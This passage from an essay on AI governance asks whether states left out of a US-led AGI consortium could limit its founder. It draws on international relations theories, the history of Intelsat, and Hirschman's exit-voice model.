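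Early influence over an AGI consortium might work the same way. If excluded states helped keep a capability for mass surveillance out of the first models, a founder that wanted it years later would have to build it, and others might notice. An excluded state should therefore care more about a say in the first model spec than about a say in a later crisis. But those first choices might come before many outside states had any votes, as the previous section's arithmetic showed.

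Time is a further difficulty, because the habits Jervis describes formed over decades in NATO and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, while Forethought's interim terms would last at most five years after AGI arrived. Jervis also accepted that America's power and insularity let it resist much of this influence, which he thought helped explain why Schweller was more convincing than Ikenberry.

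Schweller replied that Jervis's argument was very hard to disprove. If a state broke the rules, Jervis could always say that it would have broken them more often without the institution. Schweller proposed watching what happens as the dominant state weakens. If institutions change what governments want, members should break the rules less often over time, even when no one is strong enough to enforce them. If members break the rules more often, they had probably been complying because of the leading state's power. This would be a fair test for NATO or the IMF, but for AGI the answer might come too late to be useful.

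Ikenberry returned to these debates in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), which considers how his original arguments stand up to the Iraq war, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. Such an assault would not refute his theory, since leaders can misjudge their country's long-term interest, as he thinks Wilson did. But it makes the theory less comforting to an excluded state, because even if restraint benefits the founder in the long run, a particular president may not think so.

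### When the founder can go ahead alone

Ikenberry treats the weaker states' agreement as something the leading state has to earn. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), thinks the leading state can often get their agreement without making them better off than before. Some states have what he calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to set up a new arrangement by themselves. Once they do, the old situation is no longer available to anyone else. Other governments then join because being left out would be worse, even if they preferred the old situation.

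Suppose a government rates a world without the consortium at 10, membership at 7 and being left out at 4. It would prevent the consortium if it could. But if the founders can proceed regardless, its only options are 7 and 4, so it joins. Nobody forced it to sign, but it is three points worse off than it was without the consortium, so its signature shows only that it prefers membership to being left out.

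Gruber's main cases are North American free trade and European monetary cooperation. In his account, Mexico's leaders had not been eager for a free-trade deal with the United States, but they sought one after the agreement between the United States and Canada threatened to divert trade and investment from Mexico. Canada then joined the talks that produced the North American Free Trade Agreement, because the United States and Mexico could have gone ahead without it.

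In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join institutions when the balance of power would suggest they stay out, but disagrees with him about why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Only the insight bears on excluded states, and it does not depend on a general theory of how institutions grow.

Forethought's plan closely fits Gruber's account, because the founders settle the terms before inviting outsiders. To get an outsider's signature, the founder only has to make membership slightly better than being left out. In the example, any offer worth a little over 4 would be enough. The founder could offer money, model access or a seat, and would presumably choose whichever let it give up the least. It would give up little by granting a seat with no power over decisions.

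But the comparison with 10 may be unfair to the consortium, because the world would change without it too. American and Chinese companies would probably go on racing, and a small state that joined no arrangement would still have to live with whatever they built. For such a state, a consortium with a poor deal for outsiders might be better than every realistic alternative. Gruber's argument shows that the state's consent would be weak evidence of a good bargain, but not that refusing would leave it better off.

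The founder may still need some other states. A state that supplies something the project needs can ask for more than a place in the queue. The later sections on leaving and withholding examine which states could do so.

### Ordinary rules and American exceptions at the IMF

Randall Stone's theory in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) allows for votes that matter only some of the time. In this account, a state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey rules that hurt it on issues it cares intensely about, so organisations keep it involved by leaving it informal ways around the rules. Weaker members can accept this if the formal rules protect them the rest of the time. The leading state also has a reason to use the informal route sparingly, since each exception makes the organisation look less legitimate and so less useful to it.

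The IMF is Stone's main case. The previous section described how the United States uses its veto over the Fund's largest decisions, but a veto can only block decisions. Stone set out to explain how Washington controls the organisation with about 17% of the votes. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, an account of his talk about the book, only the Fund's managing director can put proposals forward. Stone argues that a weak board and a strong management give the United States a back channel. It can influence a proposal before the board sees it, so it has less need to win the vote.

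Stone's statistical tests cover how much a country may borrow from the IMF, what policies the Fund demands in return, and whether it enforces those demands when a programme goes wrong. If his theory is right, American influence should show up as exceptions to the normal rules, made only for countries important to the United States and at times when they urgently need money. Stone used the Fund's records of which conditions borrowers met, which conditions the Fund changed or waived, and when it suspended a programme. He also worked in its archives, interviewed staff and directors, and traced the crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina between 1994 and 2001. He concludes that formal rules hold in ordinary times but informal power takes over when the stakes are high.

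A country that matters to Washington may also get special treatment because its collapse would damage many other economies, and the IMF exists partly to prevent such damage. It would be hard to tell an American favour from the Fund's own judgment using statistics alone, so the archives and interviews matter because they can show who asked for what.

Poor countries can benefit from informal influence. Stone finds that often the only effective way for leaders of weak states to sway an international organisation is to ask a leading state, usually the United States, to intervene for them. The United States extracts political concessions in return, and the intervention may damage the organisation's standing with everyone else. An excluded state friendly with the United States might get better terms from an AGI consortium this way than by voting, but its neighbours would gain nothing.

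Stone's argument raises a problem for Forethought's design, which gives other countries influence only over major decisions. Stone would expect outsiders' formal rights to hold up best on routine matters, such as applying an agreed price list for model access, and worst on matters the leading state cares about intensely. If Stone is right, Forethought's design gives other countries votes on the decisions where those votes are most likely to fail. But Washington may care little about some major decisions, such as whether to admit a harmless applicant, and the votes could count there.

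The founder might also lose little power by giving outsiders a generous share of the votes. If it could shape proposals through the company that builds the models or the officials who run the project, it might let outsiders hold far more than the 33% in Forethought's plan and still usually get its way. Excluded states should therefore ask who drafts the proposals as well as who votes on them.

Nothing guarantees that the founder will settle for occasional exceptions, either. Stone describes two ways an organisation can go wrong. The United States sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The IMF stayed so close to American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. An organisation's members have to avoid both outcomes, so *Conclusions*, the final chapter of Stone (2011), treats voting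 and informal influence as coexisting ways of making decisions.

### Sharing power or only responsibility for it

Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who drew on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, saw institutions as part of how a dominant state rules. Hegemony, as he used the term, is leadership that rests mainly on consent, with force in reserve. In *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* (1983), Cox argued that international organisations spread the rules of the dominant order and make them look universal. They also recruit talented people from poorer countries and absorb ideas that might threaten the order. In his account, officials who arrive hoping to change the system from within end up working on its terms.

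Cox's example of an absorbed idea is self-reliance, which began as a demand that poor countries control their own development. International agencies adopted the word, and in his account it came to mean do-it-yourself welfare programmes that left the world economy as it was. The same could happen to a phrase like "fair share" in an AGI treaty. Everyone could endorse the phrase while the founder's staff decided what it meant.

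He also described how a leading state gathers support by first consulting the second-ranking countries and securing their backing, then seeking the consent of at least some of the poorer ones. Forethought proposes much the same order for practical reasons, but Cox would see this order as a way to present a settled arrangement as everyone's choice. He thought a dominant group has to make real concessions to keep that consent, as European employers and governments did when they accepted welfare states. An AGI founder might similarly share profits and medical advances while keeping control of the models. By the standard used here, this could count as a constraint because the founder gives something up, and it would also legitimize the founder's dominance.

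Cox's argument is hard to test because almost any result can fit it. Refusing a demand would count as the founder exercising its dominance, and granting one would count as the founder preserving it. An older study of a single American agency offers a more practical way to tell whether power is actually shared or only appears to be.

The American sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in a poor part of the South from the 1930s. The agency said it worked with the "grass roots". In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. He found that it took two forms.

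In formal co-optation, an organisation gives people visible positions because it needs to look legitimate or wants help with administration. They share responsibility for its power but not the power itself. The agency worked this way with local farmers' associations, which helped carry out programmes whose main features others had decided. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives way to people who can already hurt it, usually without announcing it. The agency at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, but it cut these purchases back under the influence of powerful farming interests working through the state agricultural colleges.

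Selznick's finding suggests that a seat will not create power. The farming interests got results because they were already powerful, while the associations were given a role because they were weak. In an AGI consortium, the Netherlands could probably win changes in private because it makes machines that chip factories cannot do without. A shared seat for a hundred poorer states would look more impressive but might change less. It could even do harm, since those governments would share the blame for decisions they had been unable to stop.

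The distinction suggests that before accepting a seat, an excluded state should ask whether its delegate can put items on the agenda and see the technical evidence before a decision, and whether any of the project's staff can be held to account for that evidence. If the founder consults the delegate only after settling the matter with its partners, the state shares only responsibility for the decision. Selznick thought formal co-optation carried some risk for an organisation, because people given a title may try to use it. In his account, organisations kept the important decisions for themselves by controlling these people informally.

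### Can a founder's own words bind it?

Schweller, Gruber and Selznick all suggest that states without material power will get little. The best reply is that a dominant state also wants other states to accept its right to lead, which they can refuse to do. If the founder cares enough about their acceptance, excluded states might be able to limit it even if approval is all they can withhold.

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009), Martha Finnemore explains why a dominant state might accept limits. Such a state can seize territory or resources, but only others can grant it legitimacy. To win their acceptance, it justifies its power by appealing to shared values and exercises some of that power through rules and organisations. Others can then judge it by those values and rules. When it breaks them, they can call it a hypocrite, and they may defer to it less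 and cooperate less readily.

The limit is loose. Finnemore regards some hypocrisy as unavoidable and even useful, since governments must balance conflicting values and their partners often prefer a polite fiction to an open quarrel. The harm to a state that breaks a rule also tends to come slowly and spread over many issues, while the benefit may be immediate. The Iraq war weakened allies' support for the United States and damaged its reputation, but by then it had already invaded.

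Frank Schimmelfennig's study of the European Union is more encouraging for excluded states. In *The Community Trap* (2001), he asked why the EU agreed to admit the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe, which needed the EU much more than it needed them. Several members expected to lose farm subsidies, regional funds or influence, and France and others preferred to offer a looser association. If self-interest and bargaining power had decided the outcome, the applicants should have got only an association.

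The applicants and their supporters inside the EU instead used the EU's own principles to put pressure on the reluctant members. For decades western European governments had declared that their community was open to all European democracies and that they regretted the division of the continent. After 1989 they found it hard to disown those statements. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. A government that has benefited from publicly invoking a principle finds it embarrassing to drop that principle when it becomes a burden. The opponents could delay and haggle, but they did not openly reject enlargement. The EU opened entry talks with the first group in 1998, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

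This is the clearest case here of outsiders with little bargaining power getting something that powerful insiders did not want to give. Their success depended on a promise that was public, often repeated and fairly specific, and on support from large members, including Germany, that had their own reasons to back them. It also depended on the reluctant members caring about their standing with governments they would have to deal with every week, and on none of those members being dominant enough to decide the matter alone. Even so, the process took 15 years, and the existing members set terms that suited them, including limits of up to seven years on the movement of workers from the new members.

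Shaming would work less well in an AGI consortium, though excluded states could improve their chances by getting promises in precise words. Forethought's sovereignty pledge could be used to shame a founder that broke it, but a founder could always claim to have kept the promise of a "fair share". Excluded states would also need allies among the smaller founders who were willing to repeat the accusation, because Washington would find a complaint from Canada or Japan harder to dismiss than the same complaint from a state outside the project.

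### If the Philippines objects

The table applies each theory to the same hypothetical decision, which makes them easier to compare. In it, the United States badly wants to deploy a model that can do most call-centre work. The Philippines, an excluded state in good standing whose economy depends heavily on such work, asks for a two-year delay. Several other excluded states support the request.

| Theory | What the United States would probably do | What the objection would achieve |
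|---|---|---|
| Ikenberry | Accept some delay or compensation if it expects to need these states' cooperation later | A real concession, provided that the founder takes a long view |
| Schweller | Deploy on schedule | Nothing, unless the founder already wanted to help |
| Jervis | Deploy on schedule, unless earlier habits and choices had changed what it wanted or had built | Little now, perhaps more in later decisions |
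| Gruber | Deploy, knowing that the Philippines would lose more by leaving | At most, enough to keep it from leaving |
| Stone | Get around any rule in its way, and accept some loss of legitimacy | Little here, though the rules would still protect it on routine matters |
| Cox | Deploy and offer retraining funds or a development programme | Some money, and a decision that looks more universal |
| Selznick | Consult the Philippines publicly and change nothing important | A share of responsibility, unless it has power of its own |
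| Finnemore | Deploy if the gain is large enough, with a justification in terms of shared values | A cost to the founder's reputation, which may matter later |
| Schimmelfennig | Hesitate if it has clearly promised to protect workers abroad | A delay or better terms, if influential insiders take up the case |

In most of these predictions, the model is released more or less on time. Ikenberry's theory gives the best chance of real restraint, but it depends on the founder expecting to need others in future. Schimmelfennig's theory gives a second route to restraint, which depends on what the founder has already said in public. Under the other theories, the Philippines could hope for compensation or for better treatment another time.

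The outcome would not always show which theory was right. A retraining fund, for example, would be consistent with both Ikenberry and Cox. To distinguish them, it would help to know whether the founder gave up something it valued, such as a profitable launch date, and whether it kept doing so after the protests died down. If it gave way on small matters but never on large ones, Stone's account would fit best. A single secret concession to a chip supplier would favour Selznick.

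It also matters how much the founder wants the decision. Under all of these theories, an objection can succeed when the founder is undecided or indifferent, if only because the objectors may have a good argument. Such cases could be numerous, and some would matter a great deal to the people affected, but they would not count as constraint.

### What Washington wanted from other states in September 2026

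Legitimacy can limit the founder only if the founder wants it. In September 2026, America's leading AI companies and its government disagreed about how much they needed other countries' agreement.

OpenAI urged the United States on 21 September to lead an international coalition to coordinate global AI standards, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). Two days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to their people must help shape them. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for common standards for testing models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

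These were requests for coordination, which OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. Neither man's reported proposals gave other countries a vote on how his company built or released its models. Standards could still limit an AI company if other governments helped write them and somebody enforced them. Excluded states would need to know whether they would help write the standards or only adopt them.

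President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was well ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, advised governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that France called for an international framework to regulate AI and that China wanted stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.

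Trump's objection to a global regulator doesn't show that he would reject a consortium, because the regulator would inspect American companies from outside, whereas the United States would dominate the consortium. But his objection does suggest that he would place little value on approval from countries outside the founding group if it came with limits on American AI.

Washington was more interested in talking to the one country it regarded as a serious rival. Ruberry described tentative American outreach to China, including a possible hotline, and Trump discussed AI with President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. This fits Selznick's analysis, since a powerful state was making private arrangements with a country that could hurt it and offering the others advice. The "Super Intelligence" initiative in October dealt with scientific research and did not change the American position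 on regulation either.

Trump's position also gives excluded states few past statements to use against him. Opponents of EU enlargement were constrained by promises their governments had made for decades. Trump openly rejects a global attempt to regulate AI and has made no comparable promise, so he could lose interest in other countries' approval without contradicting himself.

Another president might take a different view, and so might Trump if the American lead shrank. Stone expects the United States to show more restraint as its power declines, because it will then depend more on organisations that others consider legitimate. In Ikenberry's account, a founder would make its best offer while it was ahead but feared losing its lead, and in September 2026 Trump was saying publicly that he had no such fear.

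## Did other states limit the United States in Intelsat?

In 1964 the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and expected its lead to shrink. That year it founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), a consortium to own and run a single global network, and secured a permanent majority of the votes. In 1973 a new treaty replaced the 1964 one, and the United States lost its majority, its guaranteed veto and its own company's control of management. Forethought's AGI plan takes much of its voting system from the 1964 arrangement. Excluded states would want to know why the United States agreed to the 1973 treaty, and whether countries like them influenced that decision.

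### How the United States chose its partners

The United States could have built the network alone. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other government had signed an agreement, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Other governments had put no substantial pressure on Washington to share the network. It chose to share because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and wanted to reach developing countries before communism spread to them. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites would have served only rich countries.

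Within a month of the 1962 act, the US government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks, because it wanted votes weighted in its favour and expected them to want one vote per country. It also feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays at the UN, and it thought developing countries would be easy to persuade later. The US negotiated with the European states, which bargained as a bloc, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It already had a draft agreement to show before the first joint meeting, in Rome in February 1964, according to the State Department's legal adviser (Chayes, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*).

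Of the international bodies discussed so far, Intelsat is the most like an AGI consortium, because its members jointly owned a new technology that one member dominated. That member, the United States, also settled the terms with a few rich partners before others could join. Membership then grew quickly, with India, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Brazil among the countries that signed in the first six months, and Nigeria and Pakistan joining later in 1965.

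### The interim rules

Each member's voting power was based on its share of the investment, which at first depended on estimates of its international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1%, but 61% fits the rules better. Members that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Reducing 61% by 17% leaves 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. Reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, which is less than a majority.

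The governing committee had to seek unanimity and usually achieved it. When it didn't, a simple majority settled most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists fourteen matters that required more than a simple majority, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the price of using the network, COMSAT's fee and the terms for new members. On these, the United States needed 12.5 votes from other members, a little under a third of the votes they held. The fraction in Forethought's AGI plan is almost the same.

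The European founders had about 30.5 votes, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 together. The United States therefore needed at least four European votes, so the Europeans could block any of the fourteen matters if they stayed united. But on some of them this power lasted only 60 days. After that, the United States needed only 8.5 votes from other members to choose the satellites for the first global system or to approve a particular budget, contract or launch needed to build it. Canada, Japan and Australia could provide those votes without any European support. The Europeans could still block changes to prices and to COMSAT's fee.

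Later joiners could have weakened the Europeans' position further. The table shows what would have happened if they had taken up their full 17%.

| Group | Votes at the start | Votes with later joiners at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Later joiners | 0 | 17 |

In the second case, the later joiners alone could have supplied the 12.5 extra votes, so the United States could have won even if every other founder had voted no. If each group voted as a bloc, the later joiners would have been decisive as often as the Europeans, while Canada, Japan and Australia would have had no power on matters that needed 12.5 extra votes. The later joiners could have used their voting power to help the United States override the other founders as easily as to restrain it.

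COMSAT's role as manager gave the United States further influence. The company recommended which satellites to build, drafted the budgets and evaluated bids, so the committee often started from an American proposal. The American objectives in the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* for the Rome meeting included giving other countries' industries a chance to compete. But firms outside the United States received none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970).

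### What changed in 1973

The permanent treaty differed sharply from what the United States had wanted. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, the United States had proposed in October 1967 that COMSAT stay on as manager, "at least for the present", and that an annual assembly be "generally of low key importance".

| Issue | Interim rules | American position before or during the talks | Rules from 1973 |
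|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | None | Annual, with powers of review | One vote per state, with some powers to decide |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT for the time being | International director general, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Still not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) also limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board of governors, however much it used the network. Any excess was split equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three other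 governors to join it to block the second.

Small countries also gained some voice. Five or more from the same region could share a governor even if their combined investment fell below the usual minimum, though there could be only five such governors. The assembly could mostly only make recommendations, but it also decided on amendments to the treaty and confirmed the director general's appointment. A separate meeting of the network's investors set the general rules on charges. Forethought describes voting there as weighted by usage, but the treaty gave each investor one vote.

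### Why Washington gave way

The United States had promised in 1964 to hold talks on a permanent agreement, largely as a concession to the Europeans, who accepted American control at first in return for another chance to bargain. The interim treaty required the committee to report by the start of 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months.

But the promise set few requirements for what the conference had to produce. The new arrangements had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio and telephone services, and had to protect existing investments. They also had to give every member "an opportunity of contributing to the determination of general policy", a requirement that a purely advisory assembly might have met. The old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, which happened three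 years after the governments' target of January 1970. The new treaty also needed approval from members with two-thirds of the investment, so it could not take effect without the United States. Formally, the United States could have refused every concession and kept its majority.

The United States' expectation of decline is a better explanation. Forethought reports that all parties expected the American lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve. The American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period as long as possible. This fits Ikenberry's idea of a leading state that trades power for a lasting order, although the United States was also buying time. It wanted early control so it could choose satellites suited to its foreign policy, and it had that control until the network reached global coverage in 1969. By the time it gave up its majority, it had made the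 choices it cared about most.

Even a state in decline may not give way until others can take advantage of its weakness. In the early 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie. The CIA thought that France in particular saw the project as a source of political leverage. By the end of 1970, Intelsat's members had accepted the principle of regional systems "under mounting pressure" from Symphonie's backers, other west European countries and Japan. Japan and Australia, which Washington had brought in to offset Europe, also helped to broker the American concessions by writing the compromise that became the basis of the final text.

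The influence of the countries that joined later is harder to trace. Intelsat had 77 members by 1971, and the final conference needed a two-thirds majority to amend the parts of the text that were still in dispute, so both sides had reason to seek the votes of developing countries. These countries got equal votes in the assembly, which Washington had expected them to want in 1962. This suggests that their numbers mattered.

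Poorer countries did not necessarily agree with the Europeans. At the 1969 conference, Malaysia strongly supported the founding principles in the interim treaty's preamble (INTELSAT Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969)). These included a single global system, which the United States was defending against French pressure for regional ones. A poor country had good reason to prefer a single system, because a rich region with its own satellites could take its business away from the shared network.

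The promise to renegotiate therefore set a date for the talks, but the terms probably changed mainly because the Europeans were increasingly able to proceed without the United States. States that joined later may have helped to win the assembly, but there is much less reason to think they could have won the other concessions without the Europeans.

### The United States still had the rockets

The new treaty let members set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat, whose assembly could only make recommendations. But Europe had no rocket that could put the Symphonie satellites into orbit, and American policy since 1965 had been to refuse help to communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. When the Symphonie partners asked NASA for launches in 1968, it agreed on condition that the satellites were experimental and that any later service followed Intelsat's rules. The partners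 took this as a refusal and planned to use a European rocket, Europa II.

The United States had conceded in the treaty that Intelsat's assembly could make recommendations about separate satellite systems but not forbid them. It kept a way to stop them, however, by making its launches depend on the assembly's vote. In October 1970 it offered to launch a European system unless Intelsat's members rejected the system, which the Europeans took to mean a two-thirds vote against. In February 1971, after lobbying by COMSAT and the American aerospace industry, it instead required a two-thirds vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, a European system would have needed 26 supporters under the first offer and 52 under the second.

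Europa II failed in November 1971, and the European governments cancelled it in 1973. The Symphonie partners turned back to NASA, which launched their two satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. The contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones, so the satellites could not compete with Intelsat (Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*).

European governments decided in July 1973 to build a new rocket, Ariane. The Symphonie launch contract came a year later, so its terms cannot have caused that decision, but the earlier conditions probably contributed. Hubert Curien, who led both the French and the European space agencies, said that Symphonie helped bring about Ariane, which spared Europe from relying on others to launch its satellites (Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*). The governments also had other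 reasons. France had long wanted a launcher for the sake of independence, and West Germany and Britain agreed to Ariane as part of a package that included the space projects they wanted most.

American control of launches did not last. Ariane was ready in 1979, and Eutelsat, a European regional system, was operating by 1982. For a few years the United States had used its control of the technology to take back part of what it had formally conceded. The Europeans could end this only by building the technology themselves, which most developing countries had no hope of doing.

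### What allies gained and what developing countries gained

The allies gained a share of the industry as well as votes. Contractors outside the United States, mostly west European, received 28% to 37% of the spending on the fourth generation of satellites. The CIA saw this as some evidence that building up their own technology had helped them win contracts. Members also had free use of inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts, which mattered most to countries with firms that could exploit them. The right to run a separate system was most useful to states that could afford one.

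Developing countries gained most from the network itself. AT&T had been working on satellites that moved across the sky and required expensive ground stations. Intelsat used satellites that stayed above the same point on the Earth, which made ground stations cheaper and global coverage easier. By 1969 it served every continent. But the United States had planned a global system before any developing country had a vote, partly to win those countries over in the Cold War. Its armed forces also wanted simple ground stations. Developing countries benefited because American interests happened to match theirs, not because they had constrained the United States.

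Their later gains depended more on rules. They had equal votes in the assembly, some shared seats on the board, and the right to own the ground stations on their territory. A rule on prices had the clearest financial value to them.

### The same price for everyone

Under the 1973 treaty, Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service. The rule covered every applicant for service, including countries that had never joined.

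The effect of Intelsat's uniform pricing rule became clear when rich countries acquired alternatives. Suppose Intelsat charged $10 for each unit of service and sold 80 units on busy routes between rich countries and 20 in poor countries. If a rival offered service on the busy routes for $6, an ordinary company would match that price there, continue to charge $10 elsewhere, and collect $680. Intelsat would have to charge $6 everywhere or lose the busy routes. At $6 everywhere it would collect $600, and users in poor countries would keep the other $80. Forethought reports that competition did force prices down in rich countries and that the rule extended the cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher.

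This is the best evidence from Intelsat that a guarantee constrained its owners, including the United States, for the benefit of states with little power. The guarantee worked without those states having to win a vote each time Intelsat set its prices. It was also more precise than a promise of "cheap" access, because a user could compare its bill with another user's.

But the rule cost the owners more as competition grew. Regional systems took business from Intelsat in the 1980s, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it in 1984. Fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. After the Cold War, Washington also had less reason to win goodwill through satellites. Rich countries no longer supported the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

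The states that paid for the pricing rule could escape it without breaking it, by taking their business elsewhere and then stopping their support for Intelsat. The separate systems that the Europeans had fought for contributed to this. A concession that the allies won from the United States therefore later weakened a guarantee that helped poorer countries.

Developing countries probably had enough votes in the assembly to obstruct changes to the treaty. But their votes could not bring back customers, and refusing to privatise might have left them with an organisation that was losing money. A small intergovernmental body survived. Under the amended treaty, *Accord relatif à l'Organisation internationale de télécommunications par satellites*, it must check that the private company gives non-discriminatory access and serves customers who depend on it for vital connections. Equal access is a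 weaker promise than an equal price, but it kept some protection for countries with few alternatives. The original price rule had lasted 28 years, a long time for a guarantee to poor countries at richer countries' expense.

### Would the founder's lead shrink or grow?

In the 1960s, the United States needed other countries' cooperation to build a global satellite network. A telephone call has two ends, so the network required ground stations in other countries or permission to build them there. It also required radio frequencies, which countries allocated through an international body where each had one vote. An AGI project could sell its services profitably in rich countries without help from most poor ones. It would gain from a larger market, but each additional country would matter less to the product itself than it did to a telephone network.

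Military uses of AGI would also make the founder less willing to share it. Intelsat ran a commercial network while armed forces built their own satellites, yet American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to obtain some technical information. The same AGI model might both write software for a bank and plan cyber attacks. The founder would have stronger reasons to keep such a model secret, and could cite security even when its real motive for withholding access was commercial.

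Some differences favour the founder's partners. The United States needed little allied technology to build satellites, but today it depends on allies for advanced chips. Forethought thinks this would help those allies bargain for better terms. The benefits of AGI could also be so large that even a small share would be worth a great deal, which might make a founder more willing to give one away. Neither advantage would necessarily give excluded states more control.

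Whether the founder's lead grows or shrinks matters most. Other countries could catch up in satellites because launching one did not make the next much easier to design. AGI might do AI research itself, in which case the first project to build it could pull further ahead every month. Rivals might still copy its methods, steal its model weights or make their own discoveries. But Forethought accepts that if American dominance grew, the United States might be less willing than it was in Intelsat to trade later influence for early control.

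A promise to renegotiate would then hurt the states it was meant to reassure, because they would have less to offer when negotiations resumed. Intelsat's rule that the old terms continued until new ones took effect would favor such a founder. A fixed expiry date would not solve the problem by itself, because the founder would still have the models when the treaty lapsed.

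## When does a threat to leave or withhold give voice its force?

The Europeans won most of their concessions in Intelsat after they had started to build their own satellites. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this kind of leverage in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who dislikes what a firm sells can buy elsewhere (exit) or complain (voice). Members of a club or an alliance have the same choice. A state can also use exit without resigning, by withholding something the others need.

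Hirschman thought exit can fail to improve an organization. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for traffic. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The state covered the lost revenue, so their leaving put no pressure on the railways' managers.

### A game of leaving, complaining and staying

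*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a formal game between a citizen and a government. The game begins after the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. She can leave, stay silent, or complain, which lowers her payoff by c. If she complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay. Leaving is worth E to her. The government values her staying at L, which could stand for her investment, her political support or the legitimacy she lends it.

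| How the game ends | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She complains in vain, then leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains in vain, then stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve the game by starting from the last choice. A citizen who has complained in vain will leave only if E is above 0. If she is going to stay, the government does best to ignore her, because it keeps both the benefit and her loyalty. If she is going to leave, the government gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving in, so it gives in only when L is above 1. She will complain only if success is worth at least as much to her as leaving at once, so E must be no more than 1 − c.

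A citizen's voice has force only if she can credibly threaten to leave and the government needs her more than it needs what it took from her. "Loyalty" in this game means staying silent for lack of a better choice, and it doesn't imply affection.

Hirschman treated decline as an accident that managers would want to correct if they knew about it, so a complaint is useful to them even if it comes from someone who cannot leave. Clark and colleagues assume that the government acted on purpose, so it learns nothing new from a complaint. Both situations could arise in an AGI consortium. If a model worked badly in Swahili because nobody had tested it, Tanzania's delegate might only have to point this out. If the founder kept its best model from Tanzania because it profited by doing so, the delegate would need more than a good argument.

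The East German regime depended on its people but could ignore them while they had no way to leave. They mostly stayed quiet for decades, which misled most observers into thinking the regime was stable and needed little from them. In May 1989 the border between Hungary and Austria opened, giving East Germans a way out for the first time since 1961. Protesters were soon on the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the regime eventually opened the Berlin Wall.

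Some powerless groups may gain influence by organising, but they still have to threaten the other side with a loss. People who cannot leave may have more reason to organise, because they all have a stake in improving the place and the best organisers are still there. Clark and colleagues use "exit" broadly enough to cover any refusal of loyalty, including working less, so a strike by people who cannot emigrate would count. For excluded states, the equivalent would be to organise around something they could jointly refuse to supply.

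### A complaint worth $100 million

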